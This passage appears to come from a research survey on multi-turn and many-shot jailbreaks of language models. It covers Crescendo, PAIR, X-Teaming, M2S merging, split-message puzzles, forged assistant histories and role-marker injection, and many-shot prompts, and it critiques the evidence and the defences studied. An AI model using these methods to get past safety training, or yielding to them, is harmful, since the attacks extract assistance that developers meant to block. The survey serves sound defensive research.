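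|---|---|
| B | 36.2% |
| A, B | 99.99% |
| B, C | 17.3% |
| A, B, C | 99.9% |
| A, B, then C with the swear word named | under 1% |

The last row shows that naming the swear word triggers a refusal. Russinovich and colleagues take it to show the advantage of relying on the target's own output, but it is weaker evidence for that than it looks. The target's earlier replies were present in both versions, and the user's message changed to include a pointer to the swear word that the model could recognise directly.

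A second test gives better support. It cut the target's reply to B down to its first sentence, then restored the rest one sentence at a time, measuring C's chance of success at each step. The chance generally rose with each restored sentence, except where a sentence mentioned that the word was controversial. It still reached 100% with the most influential sentence removed, so no single sentence was responsible. These results come from one older model and one mild request.

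The three messages in this test are a fixed sequence. The attacker could have written them all beforehand, and yet they work only because the target's own replies stand between them. PAIR is the other way round, since the attacker model reads every reply while the target sees none of its earlier ones. The two kinds of dependence can occur in any combination:

| Attack | Later messages depend on replies | Target sees its own earlier replies |
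|---|---|---|
| A h4rm3l program | No | No |
| PAIR and TAP | Yes | No |
| Crescendo's three-message test | No | Yes |
| Crescendomation | Yes | Yes |

Russinovich and colleagues built Crescendomation to run Crescendo automatically. Its attacker model, GPT-4, writes each message using the target's latest reply, summaries of the earlier ones and a judge's scores. If the target refuses, the tool deletes the refused message from the target's conversation and tries another, up to ten times. The attacker model still has a record of the refusal.

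Deleting messages goes slightly beyond the definition of a policy, which can only add to a transcript. Some chat services allow it through an edit button. On others, the attacker has to start again, as Russinovich and colleagues did by hand. In both cases, the attacker searches across several versions of a conversation, and the attack depends on what the target wrote in the version they keep.

The Crescendo paper compares Crescendomation with other attacks on 50 AdvBench requests, with ten runs per request. One of those attacks, the Contextual Interaction Attack, writes all its preliminary questions before it contacts the target, so it is close to a fixed sequence. On GPT-4, Crescendomation succeeded in 56.2% of runs on average, the Contextual Interaction Attack in 35.6% and PAIR in 40.0%. On Gemini Pro, Crescendomation succeeded in 82.6%, the Contextual Interaction Attack in 42.4% and PAIR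 in 33.0%.

Much of the gap disappears when a request counts as broken if any of the ten runs succeeded. By that measure, Crescendomation scored 98% on GPT-4 and the Contextual Interaction Attack scored 82%. On Gemini Pro, they scored 100% and 92%. Crescendomation also retried within each run, so even the single-run gap cannot all be due to its use of replies.

Crescendo can get past a defence that stops most single-message attacks. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025) tested it on a model with circuit breakers, a type of training that disrupts the model's internal processing when it starts to produce harmful content. An automated scorer marked 54.2% of the Crescendo attacks as successful. In earlier work, single-message attacks that were not used in the model's training succeeded 3.8% of the time on average. The two figures are not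 directly comparable, because they come from different experiments and each Crescendo attack could use up to ten turns and ten deletions. The scorer also made some mistakes, and the researchers carried out five attacks by hand to confirm that the defence failed.

There is also some evidence that the order of the earlier exchanges matters. In *State-Dependent Safety Failures in Multi-Turn Language Model Interaction*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) kept the final message the same and changed the exchanges before it. The target complied less often when they shuffled those exchanges, removed some of them or inserted a refusal. In a related test on Llama 3 8B, removing the entire history reduced the success rate more than removing any other component of their attack.

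Their tool writes the history into each new prompt, though, and replaces refusals with bland text, so the target reads an edited account of the conversation. The results show that the text of a history affects the next reply, but the target need not have written that text.

### Five attacks under equal conditions

Most of these comparisons are weakened because each attack has its own budget and often its own judge. To remove these differences, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MT-JailBench*, rebuilt five multi-turn attacks from interchangeable parts and ran them on the same 159 requests from HarmBench. Qwen 2.5 32B wrote the messages for every attack.

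Two of the attacks, Crescendo and X-Teaming, generate their messages online, writing each one in light of the conversation so far. In X-Teaming, a language model first draws up a plan with a persona and a context, then adapts it. The other three generate their messages offline, as a sequence planned before the conversation begins. Chain of Attack uses questions that move closer in meaning to the request, Foot-in-the-Door escalates gradually from a harmless request, and ActorBreaker builds its questions around people or things connected with the topic.

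All three offline attacks can reword a message when a reply goes badly, and Chain of Attack can also go back a step, so they are not strictly fixed sequences. The comparison is therefore between attacks that use replies for every message and attacks that use replies mainly to recover when one goes badly.

Zhang and colleagues first varied how much interaction each attack was allowed. The generous setting followed each attack's original design and allowed up to 50 exchanges with the target. The tight setting allowed ten exchanges and at most three retries per turn, and attacks could not start again with a new plan. On GPT-5, the tight setting cut the success rate of Chain of Attack from 81.1% to 45.9%, X-Teaming from 56.6% to 31.8% and ActorBreaker from 35.2% to 15.1%. Foot-in-the-Door fell less, from 71.1% to 65.4%, and Crescendo stayed at about 24%.

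On GPT-4o, Crescendo did better with the tight budget (79.3%) than with the larger one (74.2%). Extra attempts should not make an attack worse, so the difference of about five points is probably normal variation between runs.

The choice of judge mattered even more. Zhang and colleagues took three judges from earlier work, all of them GPT-4o with different instructions, and counted a success only if all three agreed. With the generous budget on GPT-4o, Foot-in-the-Door's success rate fell from 86.8% under its own judge to 17.6%, Chain of Attack's from 92.5% to 49.1%, and Crescendo's only from 74.2% to 64.8%. Foot-in-the-Door's success rate was more than twice as high under its own judge as under Chain of Attack's judge, although the two judges were about equally lenient on the other attacks.

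With the tight budget and all three judges, the success rates were as follows.

| Attack | Messages | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | Llama 3 70B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crescendo | Online | 67.3% | 18.3% | 63.5% | 45.9% |
| X-Teaming | Online | 59.8% | 25.2% | 59.1% | 39.0% |
| Chain of Attack | Offline | 44.7% | 11.3% | 40.3% | 34.6% |
| Foot-in-the-Door | Offline | 17.6% | 7.6% | 28.9% | 22.6% |
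| ActorBreaker | Offline | 19.5% | 10.7% | 17.6% | 18.9% |

Both online attacks beat all three offline ones on every model, though not always by much. On Llama 3 8B, X-Teaming is ahead of Chain of Attack by 4.4 points, or seven requests out of 159, which could easily be chance. On GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B, the weaker online attack beats the best offline one by 15 points or more.

To find out which part of an attack most affected its success rate, Zhang and colleagues started with Crescendo and swapped in parts from the other attacks, using GPT-4o as the target. Replacing the part that writes the messages lowered the success rate most. Changing how the attack rewords failed messages, or how it decides when to retry, had a moderate effect. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the online generators may do better because they make better use of the target's replies.

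That explanation is plausible, but the experiment cannot distinguish it from the simpler explanation that Crescendo and X-Teaming produce better messages. Besides having access to the replies, their generators have different instructions, examples and plans from the offline ones. The swaps may also have disadvantaged the offline attacks. For example, Chain of Attack normally plans several sequences and picks the best, but in this test it was limited to one.

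Another of their experiments suggests that some of the success people attribute to clever planning can come from chance. They ran Crescendo's and X-Teaming's generators up to 15 times on each request, stopping once an attack succeeded. X-Teaming used a different planned strategy each time, while Crescendo kept one strategy and relied on random variation in the wording. Crescendo's success rate rose faster in the first few runs, and the two ended at about the same rate.

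Finally, they combined Crescendo's message generator with X-Teaming's methods for rewording and retrying. The resulting attack, CrescendoX, had the highest success rate of the three on 19 of 21 target models. The swaps had used only GPT-4o, so the other 20 models are a fair test of whether the combination works more widely.

The margins varied widely. On Qwen 3.5 Flash, CrescendoX reached 65.4%, compared with 28.3% for Crescendo and 23.3% for X-Teaming. On Gemini 3 Pro, it beat Crescendo by a single request. Crescendo led on the two exceptions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 (30.8% to 24.5%) and Claude Haiku 4.5 (21.4% to 18.2%). These results use only the strictest of the three judges.

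### How much the replies add

A cleaner experiment would keep the same attack and change only what it can learn from the target. *SoK*, by Li, Wulianghai and colleagues, partly does this. They built three versions of X-Teaming with the same attacker model, seven-turn limit and number of retries. The first followed a single fixed plan, the second chose among several plans according to the scores they had earned, and the third let a language model reason about the whole history.

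| Target | Fixed plan | Choice by score | Reasoning over the history |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77% | 81% | 98% |
| GPT-4o | 54% | 64% | 82% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 47% | 60% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 27% | 34% | 47% |

Success rises at each step on all four models. The later versions also have more plans to choose from and more computation for choosing, as Li, Wulianghai and colleagues acknowledge, so feedback may account for only part of the rise. Even the fixed plan achieves between 57% and 79% of the success rate of the most adaptive version.

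If an attack depends on feedback, misleading feedback should weaken it. *D-Judge* (2026) proposes a defence that rewrites the target's replies, without changing their meaning, so that the attacker's judge misreads how the attack is going. It would not mislead an attacker who sends a fixed sequence of messages without reading the replies, although the rewritten replies might still affect what the target does next.

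The closest thing to a direct measurement of how much feedback helps the attacker comes from a different kind of attack, in which the attacker plants instructions in material that an AI agent will read. *CoER* (2026) tested one trained attacker model against the same agent with and without feedback, allowing at most three attempts. The attacker succeeded in 38.75% of 1,187 cases with full feedback, and in 29.57% when it had no record of its earlier attempts or their effects.

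The difference of 109 cases is too large to be chance, but the attacker without feedback still succeeded about three-quarters as often. That attacker also had no memory of its earlier attempts, so some of the loss may come from repeating attempts that had already failed. The comparison used only one small model, Qwen 3.5 9B, and the value of replies could be quite different in an ordinary conversation, where the target can explain why it is refusing.

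## Attacks spread over several messages, and what happens when they are merged into one

An attacker who never reads the replies can still send a fixed sequence of messages. A program that writes one is a function

F: Σ* → (Σ*)*

where (Σ*)* is the set of all finite lists of texts. It takes the request x and returns a list (m₁, …, mₙ). It is as stateless as a h4rm3l program, but it is not a string function, because a list of texts is not a text.

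In principle, fixed sequences of messages are more powerful than string functions and less powerful than attack policies. Suppose a gardening assistant refuses every request in the first message of a conversation and grants every request after that. The sequence ("hello", "water the basil today") always works, but no string function can, because a string function only writes the first message. Against the assistant with the random code, a fixed sequence fails almost every time, while an attack policy always succeeds.

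Real chatbots have no rule as simple as this, so only experiments can show how much the extra messages add to an attack's success. The obvious experiment is to flatten the attack by rewriting its messages as one. Flattening is a function, G: (Σ*)* → Σ*, so G(F(x)) takes one text and returns one text, and h4rm3l can express it. If flattened attacks work as well as the originals, a string-transformation language loses little by not having lists of messages.

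### What merging changes

Take three messages, and leave out the system prompt and the role markers. In a conversation, the target's final reply continues the text

m₁, r₁, m₂, r₂, m₃

where r₁ and r₂ are its earlier replies. After merging, the target receives m₁, m₂, m₃ and writes a single reply.

If the target answers the parts of a merged message in order, it still writes something like r₁ and r₂ before the last answer. In the earlier example about indoor herbs, the merged message would ask about "the second one" before any list exists, but the target will have written the list by the time it reaches that question.

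Merging the messages means the target reads the whole attack before it writes anything, whereas in the conversation it wrote r₁ before it received m₃. Its earlier answers also no longer appear in the transcript under the label "assistant", and any filter the operator runs on incoming messages gets one long text instead of several short ones.

### Skilled people against automated attacks

Experienced people attacking over several messages have beaten automated single-message attacks by wide margins. Li, Han and colleagues (*LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, 2024) had a group of red-teamers attack models with extra defences, using 240 harmful requests from HarmBench. Up to three people tried each request, each starting afresh in a chat window with at most 30 minutes. They could not edit the model's earlier replies. An attack counted as a success only if both a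 human reviewer and a GPT-4o classifier marked it as one.

For comparison, Li, Han and colleagues ran six automated attacks, including PAIR, all of which end in a single message. Two of the six could use the model's weights, which the human attackers could not see. The table gives results for three defences applied to Llama 3 8B. The last column counts a request as broken if any of the six attacks succeeded on it.

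| Defence | People | Best automated attack | All six automated attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit breakers (RR) | 51.7% | 5.4% | 8.3% |
| Latent adversarial training (LAT) | 75.4% | 5.8% | 10.0% |
| DERTA | 87.9% | 35.0% | 68.3% |

People also succeeded on 70.4% of the requests against a fourth defended model, CYGNET. Its developers had reported a 0% success rate for automated attacks, but in a different set-up.

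These gaps are far too large to be due to chance, but the human and automated attacks differed in more than the number of messages. Most of the red-teamers had tested at least three leading models before release, and they drew on a catalogue of tactics from dozens of commercial projects. They could read each reply and change course, and their successful attacks took 13 to 17 minutes on average. The experiment had no comparison group of equally skilled people who had to fit the attack into one message or write all its messages in advance. It therefore cannot separate the effects of skill, adaptivity and the number of messages, and Li, Han and colleagues urge caution in comparing the human and automated figures.

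The study left out Crescendo because its code was not yet available. In the later test of a model with circuit breakers, automated Crescendo did about as well as the people in this study. The scoring differed, but the similar results suggest that a language model can replace much of the human skill.

The successful conversations, including some from a separate test on biosecurity questions, became a public dataset called Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks (MHJ). It has 537 conversations and 2,912 user messages, an average of about 5.4 messages per conversation.

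### Merging the human conversations

Ha, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *One-Shot is Enough*, merged each MHJ conversation into a single message with a method called M2S, for "multi-turn to single-turn". M2S drops the target's replies and puts the user's messages into a bulleted list, a numbered list or a list inside a short Python program. Each format includes an instruction to respond to the items in order. A few lines of code can do the conversion, which cut the average length from 2,732 tokens to 1,096.

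GPT-4o scored the replies from 0 to 1 using StrongREJECT, a set of instructions for grading how much a reply helps with the harmful request. Ha and colleagues counted scores of at least 0.25 as successes because that threshold best matched two safety experts' labels.

| Target | Original messages | Bullets | Numbers | Python | Best of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71.5% | 81.4% | 68.2% | 85.8% | 89.0% |
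| Llama 3 70B | 67.0% | 63.1% | 62.6% | 59.2% | 70.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 80.1% | 88.8% | 87.5% | 86.8% | 95.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 88.5% | 83.2% | 87.3% | 88.6% | 95.5% |

Ha and colleagues' headline figures, success rates of 70.6% to 95.9% and gains of up to 17.5 points, come from the last column, where the merged attack gets three attempts and the original conversation gets one. Taken singly, the merged prompts beat the originals in six of the 12 comparisons and did worse in the other six. Their success rate averaged 78.5%, against 76.8% for the originals, so merging made little difference overall. On two further collections of multi-message attacks, the merged prompts, again taken singly, did better in 16 of 24 comparisons, worse in six and equally well in two.

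The merged prompts were less likely to get the most harmful answers. The share of replies with a perfect score of 1 fell in ten of the 12 MHJ comparisons. On GPT-4o-mini, it dropped from 31.7% to between 15.6% and 22.9%. One possible reason is that a target answering five or six questions in one reply gives less detail on each.

Merging also made the attacks easier to detect. Llama Guard 3, a model that screens text for harmful content, classified 66.1% of the original conversations as safe, but only 56.6% to 58.5% of the merged prompts, depending on the format. Ha and colleagues conclude that merged prompts get past such filters more easily, but this is true only if the attacker can try all three formats, which raises the share classified as safe to 71.0%.

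The comparison also favours the merged prompts because the red-teamers wrote their messages in response to particular defended models, and Ha and colleagues tested them on different ones. A message that answers one model's reply may make little sense after another's. The "original" column therefore shows how well fixed sequences transfer to new targets, and a person talking to GPT-4o directly might have done better. This is a reasonable way to compare fixed sequences of messages with single prompts, but a poor test of human attackers.

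M2S also starts only from successful conversations, which human red-teamers had already found by reading the model's replies. It supplies the flattening function G, while the red-teamers filled the role of F. As with PAIR, a string function can express the finished attack but not the search that found it.

Ha and colleagues looked for tactics that depend on separate messages and singled out two, telling the target to continue after a refusal and inventing a moral dilemma. Their counts give little support for the idea that either tactic needs separate messages. Of 18 conversations that used the first tactic, one fell from a high score to zero after merging, while two rose from zero to a high score and ten stayed high. For the moral dilemma, four of 77 fell and 13 rose.

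### The same words, whole or in pieces

Besides merging the messages, M2S adds wording through its lists and code, and that wording might itself help an attack. Gibbs, Kosak-Hine and colleagues (2024), in *Emerging Vulnerabilities in Frontier Models*, avoided this problem by writing each attack as one text and sending it either whole or in pieces. The text lists stand-ins for certain words, then gives a sentence that the target has to decode. In their harmless example, "build an interesting birdhouse" means "write an academic paper". In the split version, each word pair arrives as a separate message, and the coded sentence comes last.

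Broomfield, Gibbs and colleagues turned this design into a general test in *The Structural Safety Generalization Problem* (2025). They link pairs of inputs that have the same meaning and are equally harmful, such as a text and a split or translated version of it. A system is safe across a link if a safe reply to either input guarantees a safe reply to the other. A system has structural safety generalization if it is safe across all reasonable links of this kind.

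Across eight models, the attack succeeded 21.0% of the time when sent as one message and 24.1% when spread over several. These averages come from 382 prompts, or about 48 per model. Gibbs and colleagues ran each prompt once in each form and labelled the replies by hand.

Although the averages were similar, splitting and merging did not always work for the same attacks. On Claude 3 Opus, 41.7% of the attacks that worked in either form worked only when split, 8.3% worked only when merged, and half worked both ways. On GPT-3.5, by contrast, every attack that worked when split also worked when merged, and a third of the successful attacks worked only when merged.

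These percentages are based on very few attacks. The figures for Claude 3 Opus match counts of five and one out of 12 successes, or ten and two out of 24. If the two forms were equally effective, chance would produce a split at least as uneven as five to one about 22% of the time, and at least as uneven as ten to two about 4% of the time. Because each prompt ran only once, some attacks that "worked only when split" may have succeeded by chance.

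Comprehension explains part of the pattern. GPT-3.5 understood 25.0% of the puzzles sent whole and only 16.7% of those sent in pieces, so it had fewer chances to give a harmful answer to the split version. Among the prompts the models understood, the average success rate was 28.7% for those sent whole and 36.1% for those sent in pieces.

Broomfield and colleagues also break down results for five models by the required form of reply. When the reply had to be in a simple letter-shifting cipher, the split attack succeeded more often than the single message on three of the five models. When it had to be in Welsh or Tamil, the single message succeeded more often in nine of ten comparisons. The largest gap was on a preview version of GPT-4, where attacks asking for Welsh succeeded 58% of the time in one message and 4% when split. Splitting a text can therefore greatly change the success rate, but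 whether it helps the attacker depends on the model and the form of reply.

One published conversation with Claude 3 Opus suggests how splitting an attack across messages can help it succeed. After each word pair, the model repeated the growing list and offered to apply it to a sentence, so the transcript already contained many such offers when the coded sentence arrived. The model refused the same text when it was sent as one message. The earlier offers may have made the difference, but a single example cannot establish this.

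Splitting an attack can also give a filter more chances to catch it. Gibbs and colleagues tested a filter based on GPT-4 that blocks a conversation if it flags any one message. It let through 14.1% of attacks sent as one message and none of the split ones. It wrongly flagged 2.1% of harmless split conversations, but that rate rose to 35.7% when they contained toxic words.

Broomfield and colleagues propose a defence that is itself a kind of flattening. A language model first rewrites the input as a plain English instruction. If the target refuses that version, the system refuses the original too. On attacks that hid text in images, this reduced the success rate on GPT-4o from 44% to 6%, while refusals of harmless prompts rose from 13% to 17%. They did not report how well the defence works on text split across messages.

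### Whether longer sequences work better

In *MultiBreak*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a collection of 10,389 fixed message sequences for 2,665 harmful requests. A language model receives a request and a number from two to six, and writes that many messages at once. This is the function F, with the length as an extra setting.

Song and colleagues tried each sequence on four open models and had automated judges assess the replies. They kept the sequences that succeeded in at least 75% of model-judge pairs, trained the generator on them, and repeated the process. A second model rewrote sequences that worked on only some of the models.

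The advantage of message sequences over single-message attacks on the same requests grew with the number of messages. Among the kinds of request for which single messages rarely succeeded, the gain from using six messages reached 44.8 points.

The comparison is uneven, so the evidence for longer conversations is weaker than it looks. The collection contains only sequences that had already worked on several models, while the single messages came from a different generator and did not go through the same selection. Some of the gain may therefore come from the quality of the messages or the selection, and the experiment cannot show how much.

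A smaller test on 50 new requests avoids the selection problem. It compares the plain requests, taken from another dataset, with newly generated sequences.

| Target | Plain request | 2–6 messages | 7–10 messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (7B version) | 14.0% | 16.8% | 17.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.0% | 20.8% | 14.8% |
| Qwen3 8B | 8.0% | 14.8% | 16.8% |

The gains are much smaller, and on Llama the longer sequences did worse than the shorter ones. The number of messages may explain little of these gains, because a single well-disguised message might also have done better than the plain request.

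The pre-written sequences also did better than X-Teaming, an attack that reads the model's replies. With one attempt per request on GPT-4.1-mini, the sequences succeeded 71.0% of the time and X-Teaming 49.9%. GPT-4.1-mini was not among the models used to select the sequences, so the result shows that they transfer well. Reading replies may still help, since X-Teaming started from scratch with each request and normally makes several attempts. The results are also uncertain because measured success depends on the judge. On the DeepSeek model, the collection's first-attempt success rate was 83.3% according to Llama Guard and 26.6% according to GPT-4o-mini.

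### Conversations that never took place

In all these attacks, the target writes its own side of the conversation, but some services do not require this. *Jailbreaking is (Mostly) Simpler Than You Think* (Russinovich and Salem, 2025) describes services that keep no record of a conversation between calls. The customer's software sends the whole transcript each time, and the service accepts it as genuine. An attacker can therefore invent earlier replies and label them as the target's.

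Russinovich and Salem call their version the Context Compliance Attack. In the invented history, the assistant discusses the topic and offers to go further. The attacker's only new message accepts the offer. In the garden example, the transcript would show the assistant explaining how to water basil and asking whether it should water the plant today, followed by the user's "yes".

A program can write this entire transcript from the request alone. Its type is

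H: Σ* → ({user, assistant} × Σ*)*

which means that it returns a list of texts, each with a role attached. The attack needs role-marked messages but no interaction, because the attacker sends everything in one call and the target replies once. Microsoft's PyRIT, a toolkit for testing AI systems, files its version of the attack under "single_turn". As with a fixed sequence, h4rm3l can produce the words but cannot attach the roles.

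Russinovich and Salem tried the attack on 11 harmful tasks with a range of models, allowing up to five attempts per task and checking the results by hand. The attack succeeded on none of the tasks with two Llama 2 models, all 11 with Llama 3.1 8B, and six with OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason before answering. Most successes came on the first attempt. They did not test the same words sent as an ordinary user message, so the results do not show how much the false label "assistant" contributed.

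In *Dialogue Injection Attack*, Meng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out that a user might type a chat template's role markers into a single ordinary message. If the service treats those markers as real, the model receives the same input that a genuine earlier exchange would have produced, so a string function can write the whole invented history.

The attacker has to know which markers the target uses. Meng and colleagues argue that this is often possible, because many developers build on openly published models and find the template hard to change. In their experiment, retraining a small Gemma model to use Llama's template lowered its instruction-following score from 41.2 to 28.8. A service can block this attack by treating markers typed by users as ordinary characters.

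Russinovich and Salem propose two remedies for transcripts that the customer supplies:

- **Keep the history on the server.** The service uses its own record of what the target wrote, so the customer cannot alter it. Storing every conversation for every user may be expensive.
- **Sign the history.** The service attaches a cryptographic signature, a code that only it can produce, and rejects any transcript that no longer matches. The signature has to cover the conversation as a whole, because otherwise an attacker could rearrange genuine replies into a conversation that never happened.

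Neither remedy protects a model whose weights are public, since whoever runs it controls the entire input. Russinovich and Salem suggest that such a model would itself have to reject unsigned histories. Signatures also don't stop a genuine fixed sequence, in which the target wrote every reply. Prompts that present invented dialogues as examples within one ordinary message get around both remedies.

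### Which part of "multi-turn" survives

Merging the messages into one preserves the attacker's wording and the order of the questions, and on average it preserves most of the success rate. Merged MHJ conversations did no worse than the originals on the usual measure, though the answers were less often of the most harmful kind. Splitting a fixed text across several messages raised the success rate by about three points. The large advantage of human red-teamers over automated attacks is therefore weak evidence that using separate messages contributes much to an attack's success.

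A string function is a less reliable substitute for any particular attack. Some attacks worked only when spread over several messages and others only when merged into one, so a developer who tests one form can miss failures in the other. Repeated runs would show how many of these differences are not due to chance.

Merging removes the target's earlier replies as separate entries in the transcript. If the service accepts an invented history, an attacker can put such entries back without interacting with the target. Only a real conversation makes the target answer the early questions before it receives the later ones. To measure what that adds, researchers could send the same final message after the target's genuine replies, after similar replies written by someone else, and in a merged prompt with no earlier replies.

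## Long prompts filled with examples

Language models can pick up a task from examples in the prompt, which is called in-context learning. Given a list of English words with their French translations and then one more English word, a large enough model will usually supply the French. The model's weights don't change, so the effect lasts only while the examples are in the prompt. Huang's string compositions already use in-context learning, since each prompt includes a few harmless questions and answers in the required code.

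Many-shot jailbreaking uses the same ability to override a refusal. In *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024) filled long prompts with invented exchanges in which an assistant complies with requests that a real one would refuse, and put the actual request at the end. Suppose a gardening assistant has learned in training to refuse all requests. The prompt would show another assistant agreeing to a couple of hundred requests, such as pruning the roses or feeding the fern, and then ask for someone to water the basil today. The attack became practical when developers lengthened the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. According to Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), a plain-language account of the research, windows grew from about 4,000 tokens at the start of 2023 to a million or more in some models.

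Anil and colleagues generated the examples with a model that followed instructions but had not been trained to refuse. They shuffled the examples, formatted them as a dialogue and sent everything as a single query. The table shows what share of Claude 2.0's replies were harmful for each of four kinds of request. A classifier distinguished harmful replies from refusals, and it agreed with human labels about 98% of the time.

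| Examples | Violence and hate | Deception | Discrimination | Illegal or regulated goods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| 8 | 0.4% | 1.2% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| 16 | 0.0% | 5.9% | 2.0% | 0.4% |
| 32 | 3.9% | 18.4% | 8.2% | 11.7% |
| 64 | 13.7% | 36.7% | 33.2% | 31.3% |
| 128 | 28.9% | 51.2% | 64.5% | 39.8% |
| 205 | 39.1% | 72.7% | 67.6% | 57.4% |

On yes-or-no questions that test for psychopathic attitudes, Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B all gave the undesirable answer almost every time when the prompt held about 128 examples. Such answers are much easier to elicit than detailed help with a crime. On the HarmBench requests, 128 examples succeeded 31% of the time against Claude 2.0, compared with 2% for PAIR, the best of the earlier attacks on that model.

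### The power law

Success rates say little when an attack almost never works, so Anil and colleagues also measured the probability that the model assigns to particular harmful answers. With n examples in the prompt, they found

−E[log P(harmful answer | n examples)] = Cn⁻ᵅ + K

The left side is zero when the harmful answer is certain, and it grows as the answer becomes less likely. If K is zero, the graph is a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. Its intercept, the height at one example, depends on C. Its slope is −α, so a larger α means each additional example helps the attacker more. If K is above zero, the curve levels off, and more examples eventually add almost nothing.

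Anil and colleagues plot these lines without listing C or α, but the deception column gives a rough idea of how the law works. At 16 examples the success rate was 5.86%, and −log 0.0586 is 2.84 (in natural logarithms). At 128 examples it was 51.17%, which gives 0.67. Eight times as many examples therefore divided the measure by 4.2. With K set to zero, that makes α about 0.69 and C about 19. The resulting curve predicts 17% at 32 examples and 34% at 64, close to the measured 18% and 37%. It predicts only 62% at 205 examples, where the attack reached 73%. (The law concerns average log probabilities rather than success rates, so these constants are only illustrative.)

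Suppose an attacker gets a 51% success rate from 128 examples. Doubling C raises the number of examples needed for the same rate to about 350, while halving α raises it to 128², or 16,384. An attacker can overcome a defence that only raises the intercept by using a longer prompt, but a defence that flattens the slope can make the required prompt too long to be practical.

In-context learning on harmless tasks, such as answering trivia questions, follows power laws too. Anil and colleagues offer a simple model of why. Suppose each example contributes a vector (a list of numbers), one part of the network averages these vectors, and the rest of the network turns the average into an answer. As n grows, the average settles towards a limit. The random errors around that limit cancel out to first order, and what remains shrinks like 1/n:

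expected success with n examples ≈ success in the limit + constant/n

This is a power law with α = 1. It is a sketch of a possible mechanism, and Anil and colleagues did not test whether real models work this way. If the same mechanism causes both the attack and ordinary learning from examples, it may be hard to remove one without damaging the other. Within the Claude 2.0 family, larger models also had steeper slopes, so the models that learned better from examples were easier to attack.

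### Training against the attack

Anil and colleagues trained models to give harmless answers to many-shot prompts, using supervised examples and reinforcement learning (training by reward). This raised the intercept but hardly changed the slope. Ordinary safety training had the same effect.

In *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) got a different result with Llama 3.1 8B. They fine-tuned it on about 4,000 conversations, some harmless and some containing the attack followed by a proper refusal. They also tested input sanitization, in which the service strips the real role markers from what a user types, so the attacker has to make up substitutes such as a bracketed "Assistant". The table gives the share of inappropriate replies, averaged over two AI judges. The prompts had 48 examples, except in the third set of questions, where only 28 fit.

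| Requests | No defence | Markers stripped | Fine-tuned | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful questions, set 1 | 45% | 1% | 2% | 2.5% |
| Harmful questions, set 2 | 29% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Harmful questions, set 3 | 21.5% | 0% | 4% | 0.5% |
| Insulting the user | 96.5% | 63.5% | 1.5% | 1.5% |

Fine-tuning also flattened the slope, in some cases completely. Ackerman and Panickssery credit this to the made-up role labels in their training data, without which the model did not generalize beyond what it had seen. Anil and colleagues trained on prompts with up to ten examples and tested on prompts with up to 30. Ackerman and Panickssery tested only lengths that their training had covered, so their result doesn't show that the defence holds for much longer prompts.

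They project that on one set of questions the fine-tuned model would begin to fail at around 256 examples, or 32,000 tokens, and they put the model's context window at 8,000 tokens. But Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, ran Llama 3.1 models on prompts of up to 128,000 tokens, well beyond the projected failure point.

### Rewriting the prompt

A service can also add its own text to a prompt before the model reads it. Anil and colleagues tried this on prompts with 205 examples, which succeeded 61% of the time without a defence. Adding 20 examples of refusals before the prompt reduced the success rate to 54%, and adding a written warning before and after the prompt reduced it to 2%.

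Position may explain much of the difference. In *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took attack prompts containing 32 examples and added one fixed example of a refusal. The attacks succeeded against Llama 3.1 8B 63.5% of the time with no defence, 58.0% with the refusal at the start, 42.5% with it in the middle and 4.2% with it after the final request. The model's scores on ordinary tasks barely changed, and it refused harmless requests about as often as before. But the added text is the same for every prompt, so an attacker who learned it could try to design a prompt to counteract it.

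Chen and colleagues explain the attack as a temporary form of harmful fine-tuning. They measured the model's internal state for the same harmful request after 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 examples. The state moved step by step from the region typical of harmful requests to that of harmless ones, which fits their explanation. Their mathematical argument adds less support because they assume that reading examples acts like a small training step.

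Defences that work on short prompts can also fail on long ones. In *Constitutional adapters* (2026), a protective system prompt lost its effect as harmless padding grew, and eventually did worse than no system prompt. Defences that changed the model's internal activity at every token remained effective. *LongPIBench* (2026) reports a similar failure of defences against instructions hidden in documents. Several that had kept attack success rates near 0% on short inputs let every attack through in most of the long-input tests.

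### Whether more examples still help

On recent models, the attack's success rate still rises with more examples, but it starts much lower. Chen and colleagues found that prompts with 32 examples succeeded on about 10% of HarmBench requests with GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. With 256 examples, the success rate reached only 10.7% on Gemini 2.5 Flash and 12.1% on DeepSeek-V3. Attacks that use the target's replies did far better on GPT-4o, where Crescendo succeeded on 46.0% of the same requests and X-Teaming on 89.3%.

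For Qwen 2.5 7B, Chen and colleagues report a success rate of 39.5% with 32 examples in their main results but 22.0% in their test of longer prompts, so the exact figures need some caution.

Polyakov and Kuznetsov (2026), in *Involuntary In-Context Learning*, gave a newer model, GPT-5.4, a few harmful examples in plain question-and-answer form and got no successes in 50 attempts, although other ways of presenting the examples did work. A few examples also did almost nothing to Claude 2.0, so this result doesn't show how GPT-5.4 would respond to several hundred.

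Kim and colleagues question whether the examples matter in the way the power law suggests. They tested Llama and Qwen models on 50 harmful requests, shuffling the examples five times for each condition. Most of the prompts opened with an instruction to play a secret role. As the prompts grew longer, success peaked at around 512 to 1,024 tokens, fell, and rose again near the maximum length.

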